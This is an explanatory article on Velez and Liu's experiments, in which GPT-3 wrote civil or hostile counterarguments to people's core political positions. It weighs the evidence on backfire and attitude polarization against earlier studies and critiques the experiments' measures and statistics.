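# AI-written counterarguments on people's core political issues: the Velez and Liu experiments on persuasion and backfire

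## The dispute over backfire and the design of the study

Between September 2022 and October 2023, Yamil Velez and Patrick Liu, political scientists at Columbia University, ran five survey experiments on how people respond to arguments against the political positions they care about most. In the experiments, reported in *Confronting Core Issues* (2024), participants named such a position in their own words, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 immediately wrote arguments against it. Civil arguments left participants' views unchanged or softened them, while hostile arguments, which attacked participants for holding the position, hardened their views on some measures.

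The experiments are part of a long dispute in political psychology. Some researchers had reported that people become more convinced of their views after they meet contrary arguments or evidence. If people usually respond this way, public debate entrenches disagreement and fact-checking strengthens belief in the errors it targets. Other researchers looked for the same response in much larger samples and seldom found it.

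In this literature, attitude polarization means that a person's view grows stronger or more extreme after they encounter opposing or mixed arguments. The term refers to individuals, not to political parties drifting apart. A backfire effect occurs when a correction or counterargument moves someone away from the position it supports. The term comes from research on factual errors, but writers now apply it to opinions too. Moderation is the opposite of polarization and means that the view becomes weaker or less certain.

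### Experiments that reported hardening

An experiment on capital punishment did much to popularize the idea that evidence can harden opinion. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) picked 48 Stanford undergraduates, half firm supporters of the death penalty and half firm opponents. Each student read two invented studies, one indicating that executions deter murder and the other that they do not, and then rated, on a scale from −8 to 8, how far their own views had moved. Supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points further against it.

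The design Lord and colleagues used has two flaws. The students estimated their own attitude change, and researchers who later measured attitudes before and after the reading did not find polarization. Lord and colleagues also gave everyone the same mixed evidence, so they had no control group. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2018) repeated the procedure with 118 people recruited online and found the same self-reported hardening (shown in the online appendix). When they randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence, they found no hardening, and people moved, if at all, in the direction of the evidence.

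Taber and Lodge, at Stony Brook University, made a more careful case for polarization in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006). They worked from the theory of motivated reasoning, which holds that people judge information partly by whether it supports what they already believe or want to believe. On their account, people feel liking or dislike for a familiar political name or issue before any deliberate thought, and that feeling steers their reasoning. They therefore expected people to rate arguments for their own side as stronger than arguments against it (a prior attitude effect) and to spend more effort attacking arguments they dislike than testing those they like (a disconfirmation bias).

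Taber and Lodge ran two experiments, with 126 and 136 students, on gun control and affirmative action. They took their arguments from real interest groups and told the students to be even-handed. They found both biases. Students with strong views or good political knowledge spent roughly a quarter to a half longer on arguments they disagreed with, and the extra thoughts they wrote down were nearly all disparaging. To test for polarization, Taber and Lodge regressed students' attitudes after the reading on their attitudes before it. A slope of 1 means no change, and a slope above 1 means that people on both sides became more extreme. Among students who rated arguments on affirmative action, the most knowledgeable third had a slope of about 1.27, which means their attitudes became about 27% more extreme. Students with weak views or little knowledge mostly did not polarize. Here too, no comparison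 group read something unrelated.

Nyhan and Reifler (2010), in *When Corrections Fail*, extended the idea from opinions to facts and named it backfire. Their participants read mock news articles in which a politician made a misleading claim, and for a random half, the article then corrected the claim. In the 2008 working paper, Nyhan and Reifler defined backfire as a correction raising belief in the false claim, by a statistically detectable amount, within the ideological group already inclined to believe it. The best-known case concerned weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. According to a Washington Post summary that Nyhan reproduced in *Corrections research in Washington Post*, 34% of conservatives who read only the Bush administration's claims thought that Iraq had hidden or destroyed its weapons before the invasion, compared with 64% of those who also read the refutation. Such figures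 came from small samples. The first Iraq experiment had 130 participants, all undergraduates at one Catholic university, and only some of them were conservatives.

### Larger studies that mostly did not find it

Wood and Porter (2019) tested corrections on 52 political issues, in five experiments with more than 10,000 people, and failed to reproduce the backfire effect. By Guess and Coppock's count, 36 of those tests followed the Nyhan and Reifler design, and one of the 36 showed backfire.

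Guess and Coppock chose conditions that should have favoured backfire. They ran their gun-control experiment about ten days after the mass shooting at an Orlando nightclub in June 2016, with a nationally representative sample of 2,122 people. Participants saw either invented research linking strict gun laws to fewer gun deaths, invented research linking them to more, or no research. Two further experiments covered the minimum wage and capital punishment, with 1,169 and 686 participants according to the corrected counts in the paper's *Errata*. Neither supporters nor opponents moved away from the information in any of the three experiments.

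Guess and Coppock were also exact about what such a result can prove. For a person *i*, let Y_i(neg) be the attitude after reading information against a policy and Y_i(control) the attitude after reading none. The effect on that person is

τ_i = Y_i(neg) − Y_i(control),

and a τ_i above zero is what they call backlash, here the same thing as backfire. Nobody can observe both attitudes in one person, so an experiment can only estimate the average of τ_i over a group. An average above zero proves that at least some members of the group backfired. An average below zero does not prove that nobody did. Every randomized experiment on the question shares this limit, including those of Velez and Liu.

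Coppock went on to argue that persuasion works in much the same way on everyone. In 20 survey experiments, Coppock (2016), in *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable*, found an average shift of 0.21 standard deviations towards the information, and no subgroup that moved away from it. Coppock (2023), in the book *Persuasion in Parallel*, reached the same conclusion from a wider range of experiments. The theory behind this work is Bayesian: people combine what they thought before with what they have just learned, roughly as

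new view = w × old view + (1 − w) × information,

where w lies between 0 and 1. A person who follows this rule can ignore new information almost entirely, with w close to 1, but cannot move away from it. As Guess and Coppock point out, less simple Bayesian models do allow polarization, because two people may disagree about what a given piece of evidence implies. Backfire therefore would not refute Bayesian reasoning in general, only this tidy version of it.

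### The defenders' reply

Believers in polarization responded to the null results by arguing that people defend an attitude only when it matters to them and something provokes them. The large studies, they said, had asked many participants about issues they did not much care about, using material too mild to provoke anyone. Taber and Lodge had already attributed earlier failures to find polarization to "rather cold arguments", and had predicted that the people with the strongest attitudes would be the most biased. Velez and Liu also point to Nyhan and Reifler's second Iraq experiment, where backfire appeared only among conservatives who rated Iraq the country's most important issue. Nyhan and Reifler noticed this after the fact, in a small subgroup, so it justifies little more than running a better test.

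Researchers had tried to meet the objection by choosing issues that were prominent in the news. But an issue can dominate the news without mattering much to a given person. Somebody whose family depends on veterans' services, for example, may not have strong views on abortion or guns. The answers that Velez and Liu collected in their first three experiments fell into 66 topics. The five most common (abortion, health care, gun control, immigration, and climate change and pollution) together made up just under half of the answers. No topic accounted for more than a quarter, so assigning everybody the same one would have missed the main concern of at least three in four participants.

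The mismatch matters because an average can hide backfire among the people who care most about an issue. Suppose a fifth of a sample cares deeply about gun control and hardens by 0.2 points after reading a counterargument, while everyone else softens by 0.1. The average change is 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.1 = −0.04, a slight softening, and a researcher who doesn't know which participants care deeply can't detect the hardening.

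Velez and Liu write that the studies disputing polarization had not yet addressed this defence directly, which is a little overstated. Guess and Coppock had asked participants in the gun-control experiment how important the issue was, and found no detectable backfire among those who rated it highly. However, about 61% of the sample did so, which suggests that the rating hardly distinguished people who cared deeply about the issue from those who were only concerned about it, and information on either side barely changed this group's views. Coppock had addressed the other half of the objection by randomly putting some participants into a contentious frame of mind before they received information, and they still updated towards it. But nobody had let people choose the issue themselves and then attacked their position on it.

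In the essay *The Fairest Test*, Velez describes training for years in the Stony Brook tradition of Lodge and Taber, then researching Covid-19 misinformation and finding that beliefs kept moving towards the evidence, even among sceptics. The results "felt like a betrayal", and Velez wanted to give motivated reasoning its "most generous possible test". That meant anticipating Lodge and Taber's objections, such as that the issues were too distant or the information not charged enough, and designing the study to avoid them. If polarization does not appear even under conditions arranged to produce it, it is probably rare elsewhere. If it does appear, the conditions indicate where to look for it. However, the test cannot measure how often people polarize in ordinary life, where nobody arranges the conditions.

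Before language models, it was impractical to write a separate set of arguments for each of some two thousand respondents while they waited.

### How a tailored experiment works

Velez and Liu call their method a tailored experiment, meaning a randomized experiment in which a language model writes texts and questions for each participant based on what that participant has said. The basic procedure, used in Experiment 1, was as follows.

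1. Participants answered an open question asking for a political issue they cared deeply about and their position on it. The instructions gave farm subsidies as an example.
2. The survey software sent the answer to GPT-3, which condensed it into a one-sentence statement.
3. The statement came back to the participant as a survey item with seven options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A further question asked how certain they were of the position, from 0 to 100.
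4. GPT-3 wrote four short arguments for the position and four against it.
5. A random draw decided which of these the participant would read: the four in favour, the four against, or two of each. The participant wrote down a few thoughts under every argument.
6. The participant answered the personal item and the certainty question again, followed by some demographic questions.
7. A closing statement, the debriefing, disclosed that GPT-3 had produced the arguments.

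One participant wrote, "Congress should address the issue on healthcare cost." GPT-3 turned this into the item "I believe that Congress should address the issue of healthcare costs." Its arguments in favour included "Healthcare costs are a burden on many Americans," and its arguments against included "Some solutions to reducing healthcare costs could be unpopular with voters." If this participant was randomly assigned the opposing arguments, they read that sentence and three more like it, commented on each, and then rated their agreement with their own statement again.

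How strongly the counterarguments challenged a participant depended partly on how definite that person's answer had been. The participant in this example named a problem more than a policy, so the model had little to oppose, and a firm believer in cheaper health care could accept its counterargument without conceding anything. Someone who wrote in favour of universal health care would have met a more direct objection, such as longer waits for non-urgent procedures.

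Experiments 1 and 2 also varied the instructions. Some participants were told to set their feelings aside and judge whether each argument was true, and others were told to consider how it fitted their existing beliefs. The second instruction was another design choice that favored the theory, because it encouraged the kind of reasoning that should produce polarization.

The design was simpler from Experiment 3 onwards. GPT-3 wrote a full paragraph against the participant's position, and a control group read a placebo text, an unrelated passage of similar length that the software drew from four thousand news-like vignettes. This comparison separates the effect of the argument from the effect of reading any paragraph during a survey. The 1979 experiment lacked such a comparison.

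### Measuring a view that is already strong

Psychologists use "attitude strength" loosely for a cluster of traits that includes importance, extremity and resistance to change. In Experiments 1 to 3, it means only how much a person agrees with their own stated position on the 7-point item. Attitude certainty is how sure a person is of that position. Velez and Liu measured it from 0 to 100 or, in some experiments, with several questions answered from 1 to 9.

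Asking participants about their core issues creates a problem for both measures, because most already strongly agree with the position they volunteer. Someone who starts at 7 on a 7-point scale can move down but not up, so the scale cannot register a stronger view, a problem known as a ceiling effect. Taber and Lodge had also complained that the people who should polarize most under the theory have the least room to show it. They responded by adding up six items. Velez and Liu wrote new scales for Experiments 4 and 5 that asked about willingness to defend the position in public and make sacrifices for it.

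### Models, exclusions and safeguards

Velez and Liu used GPT-3 in Experiments 1 and 2. In Experiments 3 to 5 they used its successor, GPT-3.5, which had further training in following instructions. OpenAI released GPT-4 while they were writing the article, but they stayed with the older model to keep the experiments comparable.

In Experiment 1, GPT-3 returned no usable output for 17% of participants. These participants saw generic arguments instead, and Velez and Liu excluded them from the analysis, as they had planned in advance, which reduced the sample from 2,141 to 1,782. The calls to the model came before random assignment, so the exclusions cannot have biased the comparison between groups, and failure rates did not differ detectably between issues. The model also sometimes wrote items that combined two claims or attached a reason to the position, so a participant could agree with only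 half of the statement. Velez and Liu fixed this only for the last two experiments.

Columbia's ethics board approved the research, and OpenAI cleared the projects under a review process that it has since dropped. Velez and Liu passed the prompts through OpenAI's content filter and found no derogatory terms in the output. The absence of slurs did not rule out contempt, however, and in Experiments 4 and 5 they asked the model to express it. They also confined the study to opinions, partly to reduce the risk that the model would give people false information. Velez and Liu did not tell participants that they were dealing with a human, but they revealed only in the debriefing that a machine had written the arguments. The results therefore apply to arguments whose source is not stated, and people might respond differently if they knew that an AI system was arguing with them.

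## Civil counterarguments: Experiments 1 to 3

Velez and Liu modelled their first two experiments on Taber and Lodge's, using one-sentence arguments in an even tone. For the third, they had GPT-3 write a paragraph of forceful but polite disagreement. They detected no polarization in any of the three experiments, and where views moved, they became weaker or less certain. In March 2023, Velez and Liu posted a preprint that reported only these results.

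### Experiment 1: no change in strength

Experiment 1 ran from 28 September to 1 October 2022. Its three conditions were "pro" (four arguments for the participant's position), "con" (four against it) and "mixed" (two of each). The mixed condition repeats the situation studied in 1979 by Lord and colleagues, who argued that people accept the evidence they agree with and discount the rest, so balanced material should make each side's views more extreme.

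Participants also received one of two instructions at random. The accuracy instruction was to judge whether each argument was true. The directional instruction was to judge whether it fitted their beliefs, including their political loyalties and the likely feelings of people on their side. According to the theory of motivated reasoning, polarization should be greatest among people who received the directional instruction and read opposing or mixed arguments.

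Velez and Liu estimated the effects with a regression, which compares the groups while adjusting for what each person had answered before the reading:

Y = α + β₁ Mixed + β₂ Con + β₃ Strength₀ + β₄ Certainty₀ + β₅ (Mixed × Dir) + β₆ (Con × Dir) + β₇ Dir + ε

Y is the person's strength or certainty after the reading, and Strength₀ and Certainty₀ are their earlier answers. Mixed, Con and Dir equal 1 for people in the mixed condition, the con condition and the directional group, and 0 for everyone else. The remaining term, ε, is whatever the model leaves unexplained. β₂ is therefore the effect of reading four opposing arguments instead of four favourable ones under the accuracy instruction, and β₂ + β₆ is the same effect under the directional instruction. Polarization would make these numbers positive. (The equation printed in the article lacks the β₇ term, but the text describing the model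 includes it.)

The four differences in attitude strength from the pro condition ranged from −0.015 to −0.026 points on the 7-point scale, with standard errors of 0.034 to 0.038. These estimates rule out an average increase of more than about 0.06 points, although the ceiling effect could have hidden some strengthening.

Certainty differed significantly in one of eight comparisons. Under the directional instruction, people who read mixed arguments finished 0.88 points lower on the 100-point scale than those who read favourable ones (SE 0.35, or 0.12 standard deviations). This is weak evidence of moderation. If opposing arguments reduce certainty, reading four should reduce it at least as much as reading two, but reading four produced no significant drop. Velez and Liu's summary of the five experiments lists the result as "no measurable difference".

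### Experiment 2: a week's gap and a second issue

Participants in Experiment 1 answered the same questions twice within minutes, and some may have repeated their first answer to appear consistent. In Experiment 2, Velez and Liu therefore measured attitudes in mid-October 2022 and waited a week before showing any arguments. Of the 1,591 people in the first survey, 1,313 completed the second, and GPT-3 produced valid output on the core issue for 1,137 of them.

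The survey also asked each participant to choose a peripheral issue, one they followed but had no strong opinion on, from a list of ten that included foreign aid and public transportation. In the second wave, participants went through the procedure twice, once for their core issue and once for the peripheral one, in random order and with separate random assignments. This let Velez and Liu check whether the open question had brought out a different kind of attitude.

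| Measure | Core issue | Peripheral issue |
|---|---|---|
| Mean agreement with own position (1–7) | 6.76 | 5.03 |
| Mean certainty (0–100) | 96 | 65 |
| Mean certainty over seven questions (1–9) | 8.41 | 5.8 |
| Had held the position for more than four years | 76% | 41% |
| Had not discussed the issue in the past six months | 37% | 76% |
| Gave the same agreement score in both waves | 81% | 44% |

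The open question clearly elicited stronger and more durable views than the list did. Part of the difference comes from the instructions, since the survey had asked for a weak opinion on the peripheral issue. More than a third of participants had not discussed their core issue in six months, so for some of them "core" may mean a firm opinion more than an active concern.

Strength on the core issue again did not change detectably in any condition. Certainty was now averaged over seven questions answered from 1 to 9. Under the accuracy instruction, it was 0.17 points lower among people who read opposing arguments than among those who read favourable ones, and 0.18 points lower among those who read mixed arguments (SE 0.07 for both). Under the directional instruction, the corresponding differences were 0.13 and 0.05 points in the same direction, too small to distinguish from zero with confidence.

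The article gives the mean for core issues on this scale as 6.75 (standard deviation 0.80) in one place and 8.41 (0.88) in another. The second pair fits the other figures. In the first wave, 45% of participants scored the maximum of 9, which is hard to reconcile with a mean of 6.75 and so little spread. This error affects how large the result looks. Velez and Liu put the fall at about 0.09 standard deviations, which is consistent with dividing by the standard deviation for peripheral issues (1.96). Divided by the standard deviation for core issues, the fall is about 0.2 standard deviations, which is still modest but about twice as large.

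On peripheral issues, certainty under the accuracy instruction fell by 0.52 points with opposing arguments and 0.39 with mixed ones, or 0.26 and 0.20 standard deviations. These drops were much larger in points than those on core issues but roughly the same in standard deviations, because scores on core issues varied much less to begin with.

Neither experiment had a group that read something unrelated, so a gap between the con and pro groups could mean that opposing arguments lowered certainty or that favourable ones raised it. Velez and Liu measured how each group in Experiment 2 had changed since the first wave and found that the pro group had not become more certain. This is some evidence that the opposing arguments lowered certainty, but it doesn't establish how much of the fall they caused, because people who score near the top of a scale one week tend to score a little lower the next,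 whatever they read in between.

### Resistance without polarization

The participants defended their positions. Velez and Liu paid online workers to count the comments in Experiment 1 that rejected or dismissed an argument. These made up about 9% of comments in the pro condition, 17% in the mixed condition and 25% in the con condition. People also spent 5 to 6% longer on opposing arguments than on favourable ones. This is the disconfirmation bias that Taber and Lodge described, though they found a far larger difference in time among students with strong views.

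In Experiment 2, the bias was stronger on issues people cared about more. Opposing arguments raised the share of dismissive comments by 12 percentage points on core issues and by 5 on peripheral ones. Participants also rated every argument that GPT-3 had written for them, including those they had not seen earlier, on a 7-point scale from very weak to very strong. On core issues they rated the favourable arguments 2.69 points higher than the opposing ones, and on peripheral issues less than half a point higher. Some of that gap may not be bias, because people may hold a position because they find the arguments for it stronger. But the gap is the prior attitude effect that the theory predicts, and it was larger on core issues, as the theory also predicts.

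Taber and Lodge thought these biases caused polarization. In their view, a person who argues against a text accumulates thoughts and feelings that support their own position, and so becomes more convinced of it. Participants in both experiments showed the biases but did not become more convinced, so the biases alone are not enough to produce polarization.

Opposing arguments might not polarize readers, because a reader who dismisses an argument completely ends up where they started. To polarize, they must come up with rebuttals that add more conviction than the argument takes away. Three-quarters of participants' comments on opposing arguments did not reject them. Bias against opposing arguments can explain why strong views change so little, but it does not imply that those views become stronger.

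Velez and Liu criticise a strong version of the theory, which Lodge and Taber set out in a 2013 book. It holds that the automatic feelings a familiar political idea arouses are enough to make readers defensive, even when the text is neutral. Experiments 1 and 2 count against this version, but they do not rule out a weaker one in which the text itself has to provoke the reader.

### Were the arguments too weak?

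A defender of the theory could reply that GPT-3, an early model, wrote arguments so weak that participants didn't need to defend their views against them. Some were bland, such as "There is no one-size-fits-all solution to reducing healthcare costs."

Velez and Liu compared GPT-3's arguments with human ones from Kialo, a website where volunteers post, edit and rate arguments on political claims. They drew one participant's position at random from each of the 66 topics and found a matching Kialo debate for 21 of them. From each debate they took the highest-rated arguments and removed the citations. Two hundred people each read ten pairs of arguments, one by GPT-3 and one from Kialo, and chose the more persuasive argument in each pair. They preferred GPT-3's argument in 50% of the pairs that opposed the participant's position and in 40% of the pairs that supported it. GPT-3 therefore matched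 well-rated human writing on the opposing arguments, which matter most for polarization.

The comparison is limited because the raters were not the people whose positions the arguments attacked, and an argument that a bystander finds persuasive may not move a committed opponent. Kialo's users had also already debated the 21 topics, and GPT-3 may have done worse on unusual concerns.

Velez and Liu add that weak arguments should, if anything, make backfire more likely, because readers can refute them more easily and so produce more of the rebuttals that supposedly harden their views. This is a fair answer to a complaint about quality, but Taber and Lodge complained that the arguments in earlier studies were unemotional, which good arguments can also be.

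### Experiment 3: a paragraph of disagreement

In December 2022, Velez and Liu recruited two thousand people through Lucid, another supplier of survey participants, for a simpler test. They told the model to write a "paragraph-long passionate rebuttal" by someone who "strongly disagrees" with the participant. A supporter of universal health care, for example, read that health care should be a priority but that a universal system would be expensive and inefficient and would limit families' choices. The paragraph contained no insults. The control group read a placebo text.

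People who read the rebuttal scored 0.51 points lower on the 7-point strength item than the control group (SE 0.09), or 0.26 standard deviations. Velez and Liu note that door-to-door canvassing moved attitudes by a similar 0.40 scale points in an experiment by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla. Certainty, measured with seven questions, was almost the same in both groups (−0.005, SE 0.07). The rebuttal reduced participants' agreement with their position, but apparently did not make those who still held it less sure of it.

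The third of participants with the most political knowledge moved 0.43 points further from their original position than the third with the least, the opposite of the pattern Taber and Lodge had reported. The estimate is imprecise (SE 0.22, p = 0.048) and comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is better evidence that well-informed people are not more resistant than that they are more open.

Experiment 3 has the clearest effect of the three and a proper control group, but we can be less sure that it tested core attitudes. Velez and Liu did not measure attitude strength before the reading. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair, but we can't tell which participants changed or where they started. An average fall of half a point could mean that half the participants dropped by one point or that a tenth dropped by five.

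The reported effect sizes also imply a standard deviation of almost 2 points in the control group, compared with 0.78 for core issues in Experiment 2. With that much spread, a good number of people who read only a placebo must have reported low agreement with a statement of their own supposed position. Some may have answered carelessly, a known problem on Lucid. Velez and Liu had GPT-3 screen out unintelligible answers, but in a pilot about a fifth of the answers it graded "medium quality" were not legible. In other cases the model may have misstated the person's position.

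The fall appeared at every level of attentiveness and answer quality that Velez and Liu examined, so careless answers do not explain the result. But some of it may come from people who cared less about the issue than the researchers assumed.

It is also unclear why strength changed here and not earlier. The arguments were longer and more forceful, the comparison was with a placebo, the participants came from a different source, and they had no previous answer to stay consistent with. Any of these differences could have contributed. In *The Fairest Test*, Velez summarizes the civil arguments as lowering both certainty and strength, but none of the three experiments clearly showed both effects. In all three, participants gave their final answers soon after reading, so the results do not show whether the changes lasted.

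### Neutral information that did backfire

Other researchers have reported that some people hardened their positions after seeing material no more hostile than this. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) describes conversations in which a chatbot used only factual information but framed it in terms of particular values. When those values opposed a participant's earlier stance, some participants reported stronger commitment to their original position, though this does not establish that participants hardened on average.

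A much larger study did find an average effect. Alfaro, Chen and Chor (2026), in *Can Evidence-Based Information Shift Preferences Towards Trade Policy?*, surveyed about 18,000 Americans between 2018 and 2022. They showed randomly chosen participants a few plainly worded sentences about economic research, with a chart, and a control group nothing. One text reported that imports from China had led to the loss of manufacturing jobs. Another reported that imports had contributed to more jobs overall, a third that imports had come with lower prices, and a fourth that recent tariffs had raised prices.

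All four texts made people more protectionist. The three texts favourable to trade raised support for protection by about 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations on an index of five trade policy questions, a third to a half as much as the text about lost jobs. The effect persisted when Alfaro and colleagues removed the word "cheaper" from the text about prices, in case it suggested poor quality, and when they left out any mention of China. It was strongest among people who spent little time on the text and among attentive Republicans, while attentive Democrats moved slightly towards free trade, if at all. Alfaro and colleagues conclude that the texts reminded people of their existing worries about jobs and China, and that people then relied on those worries instead of the evidence.

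This result shows that an argument can backfire without being hostile, but it does not contradict Experiment 3, because the designs differ. Alfaro and colleagues chose the issue and gave everyone the same texts. They did not ask about tariffs or import limits beforehand, so a text in favour of trade opposed the views of some readers and agreed with those of others. Trade was hardly a core issue for many participants. When asked to pick three policies out of eight, only about a quarter chose limits on imports.

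The control groups also differed. In the trade surveys, only the people who received a text had just read about imports before the policy questions, so the effect could reflect both what the text said and the reminder of a sore subject. In Experiment 3, everyone wrote down their own issue before being randomly assigned to a group, so the control group had it in mind too. Alfaro and colleagues did not include a control group that read a neutral passage about trade. If the protectionist shift came mainly from the reminder, such a group should have shown much of it as well.

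## Hostile counterarguments: Experiments 4 and 5

The first three experiments could detect a weakening of views far more easily than a strengthening. Before reading any arguments, 89% of participants in Experiment 1 and 85% in Experiment 2 gave the highest possible answer, 7, to the strength question. In Experiment 3, 68% of the control group gave that answer. Even if opposing arguments had hardened everyone's views in Experiment 1, only the 11% who started below 7 could have reported it. If each of them had moved up by half a point, the average would have risen by about 0.05 points, too little for the experiment to tell from chance. The certainty questions left only a little more room. Half or more of the participants scored 100 on the 100-point version, and 31% to 45% reached the top of the seven-question version.

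The even tone of the arguments was another weakness. In *When Fact-Checks Backfire*, a podcast interview for The Atlantic (Demsas, 2024), Velez said that reviewers at the American Political Science Review had wondered whether stronger material would have produced polarization. Velez and Liu thought the criticism was fair, since language models tend to argue politely. In October 2023 they ran two more experiments, with new scales and much ruder arguments.

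### Scales with room at the top

To find better scales, Velez and Liu asked 338 people about their core issues and tried out four candidate measures:

- Participants chose eleven times between two imaginary candidates for Congress. The candidates took opposite positions on the participant's core issue and differed at random in party, race, age, career and other traits. Participants picked the candidate who agreed with them 89% of the time.
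- Participants divided $1,000 among four issue areas, one of which was their own. On average, they gave their own issue $354 more than the others.
- The attitude defense scale asked how confident they would be defending their position in settings such as a live interview or a campus speech.
- The attitude extremity scale asked what they would be willing to suffer for the position, such as losing a friend, going to jail or risking personal harm.

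Velez and Liu kept shortened versions of the defense and extremity scales, both scored from 1 to 7. In the control groups of Experiments 4 and 5, about 13% of participants scored at the top of the defense scale and fewer than 1% at the top of the extremity scale. They used the candidate choice to check the other measures because it resembles real political behaviour, but it also had a ceiling problem. The money task had no ceiling problem but was almost unrelated to the other measures.

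The evidence that the two scales measure strong attitudes is weak. People with the highest extremity score were 13 percentage points (SE 6) more likely to choose the like-minded candidate than people with the lowest. For defense, the difference was 6 points, too small to distinguish from zero, though people who scored high on defense wrote longer answers about their issue. Extremity accounted for only about 1% of the variation in candidate choice, partly because nearly everyone chose the like-minded candidate nearly every time.

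The two scales are also only moderately correlated (0.59 in the appendix text, 0.43 in its chart). Someone can be ready to suffer for a position without feeling able to argue for it on television, so an argument could raise one score without changing the other.

### What counted as hostile

For Experiment 4, Velez and Liu told the model to write an "emotionally charged" paragraph that "directly attacks what the person said". Many of these paragraphs opened by calling the participant's position "absolutely absurd". Velez and Liu also compared the vocabulary of the hostile and civil arguments. The words most typical of the hostile ones included "reprehensible", "callous" and "audacity", while those typical of the civil ones included "implementation" and "economies".

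Velez and Liu print a civil and a hostile reply to a participant who wanted to move money from the military to fighting pollution. The civil reply conceded that pollution was a pressing issue, but argued that military spending protects the country and provides jobs, and recommended balancing the two. The hostile reply asked whether the participant would endanger the country "just to appease your misguided environmental agenda" and called the suggestion reckless and irresponsible. It also argued that pollution is a global problem that money alone cannot solve.

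These arguments are mild by the standards of online abuse. The content filters kept out slurs, and Demsas said a similar attack on free public college would be about the nicest rude reply you could expect on Twitter. Velez agreed that the arguments were perhaps nicer than a Twitter troll's, and said that research ethics and the AI companies' terms of service ruled out anything much harsher. Heavier abuse might harden views more, but these experiments did not test it.

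Velez also told Demsas that the aim had been to attack the position, not the person, but the model's replies sometimes attacked both. For instance, a participant who opposed sex-change surgery for minors read a reply that condemned "your narrow-minded beliefs". The civil arguments were not always gentle either. When someone wrote that the Justice Department was obviously being used against political opponents, the civil version called the claim "baseless" and disrespectful to the department's staff. This overlap would tend to make the measured difference between the two styles smaller than the difference between real courtesy and real contempt.

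### The results

Experiment 4 ran from 9 to 12 October 2023 with 2,017 people. Each read either a hostile argument against their core position or a placebo text, then answered the defense and extremity questions. Velez and Liu adjusted the comparison for how strong and certain participants had earlier said their view was, and for their demographics, politics, political knowledge and political activity.

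Velez and Liu asked the defense and extremity questions only after the reading, but unlike in Experiment 3, they measured agreement beforehand. On that measure, 87% of participants gave the top answer, so these people clearly held the positions that the model attacked.

Experiment 5 ran from 19 to 23 October with 1,922 people. It repeated the comparison and added a third group, who read a civil argument modelled on those in Experiment 3. The table gives the difference between each group and the placebo group in scale points, with standard errors in brackets.

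| Experiment | Argument | Attitude defense (1–7) | Attitude extremity (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Hostile | +0.19 (0.07) | +0.18 (0.06) |
| 5 | Hostile | −0.02 (0.09) | +0.20 (0.07) |
| 5 | Civil | −0.22 (0.09) | +0.09 (0.07) |

The significant effects are all about 0.2 points, or roughly 3% of the scale's range. Velez and Liu compare the Experiment 4 effects with the gaps between the least and most politically knowledgeable people in the control group. The effect on defense was 17% of the gap in defense, and the effect on extremity was 56% of the gap in extremity. The second percentage is large mostly because knowledge makes little difference to extremity, where the gap was only about 0.3 points, compared with 1.1 points for defense.

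The extremity result replicated almost exactly. Across the two experiments, hostile arguments raised extremity by an average of about 0.19 points (SE 0.05), with more weight given to the more precise estimate. This increase is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The defense result did not replicate. Averaged the same way, the rise is about 0.11 points, only twice its standard error. The two estimates differ by 0.21 points, with a standard error of about 0.11, so chance could explain the difference. A ceiling effect probably does not explain it, because the share of people at the top of the scale was the same in both experiments. It is still unclear whether hostile arguments make people more confident in defending their views.

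### Did tone make the difference?

Velez and Liu conclude from Experiment 5 that vitriolic arguments were "uniquely polarizing". On the extremity scale, the hostile effect was statistically significant and the civil effect was not. But this does not establish that the two effects differ, because an estimate of 0.20 can be significant and an estimate of 0.09 not significant even when the true effects are the same. Showing a difference requires comparing the hostile group directly with the civil group, and the article does not report that comparison.

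We can approximate it from the published figures. Subtracting one effect from the other cancels out the placebo group and leaves the difference between hostile and civil. If the three groups were of similar size and had similarly spread-out answers, this difference has about the same standard error as the original effects, because each comparison involves two groups of the same size:

extremity: 0.20 − 0.09 = 0.11, SE about 0.07

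defense: −0.02 − (−0.22) = 0.20, SE about 0.09

The difference in defense between hostile and civil arguments is about 2.2 standard errors, which is moderate evidence that tone mattered. Civil arguments lowered people's confidence on this scale and hostile ones left it unchanged, which looks more like failed persuasion than backfire. Hostile arguments did harden people on the extremity scale, but civil arguments may have done so too, to a lesser degree. The difference in extremity is 0.11 points, or about 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. An experiment would need about three times as many participants to have a good chance of detecting a difference that small.

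Part of the rise in extremity might therefore come from being reminded of the issue rather than from hostility. Everyone had named their core issue earlier in the survey, but either kind of argument brought it up again, which could make people feel more committed. The small positive estimate for civil arguments is compatible with this explanation, but also with no effect.

Velez and Liu's overview of the five experiments makes the contrast between civil and hostile arguments look cleaner than it is. It lists extremity in the same row as the 7-point agreement item from the earlier experiments, and defense in the same row as certainty. The "strength" row therefore shows a fall under civil arguments in Experiment 3 and a rise under hostile ones in Experiment 4, but both the tone and the questions changed between those experiments. In Experiment 5, when people read civil arguments and answered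 the new extremity questions, their scores did not fall.

GPT-3 wrote the civil and hostile replies from separate instructions, and they differed in their reasons as well as their tone. In the pollution example, only the civil reply conceded a point and proposed a compromise. Readers may have responded to that concession as much as to the absence of insults. A stricter test would keep the reasons the same and change only the wording.

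Velez has suggested that moral condemnation may have played an important role. In a Columbia Journalism Review interview (*Q&A*, 2024), Velez said that asking the model for emotional arguments had led it to add moralizing language, such as calling a position wrong or absurd, that the earlier arguments had lacked. The experiments cannot separate the effect of this language from the effects of the anger, the direct address or the change of content.

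Experiments 4 and 5 also don't show whether the issue had to be a core one. Velez and Liu describe polarization as depending on both a strong attitude and a hostile argument. Experiment 5 varied the hostility, but neither experiment tested hostile arguments on peripheral issues. Experiment 2 had included peripheral issues, but its arguments were civil. An insulting paragraph about public transportation might have had the same effect on people who had barely thought about the subject.

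### Stronger views or hurt feelings?

Velez and Liu argue that the results are consistent with polarization. Researchers cannot observe the strength of an attitude directly, so they have to infer it, and willingness to act on a view and make sacrifices for it is a reasonable sign. By this reasoning, someone who becomes more willing to lose a friend over free public college now holds their view on it more strongly, even if they had already chosen "strongly agree".

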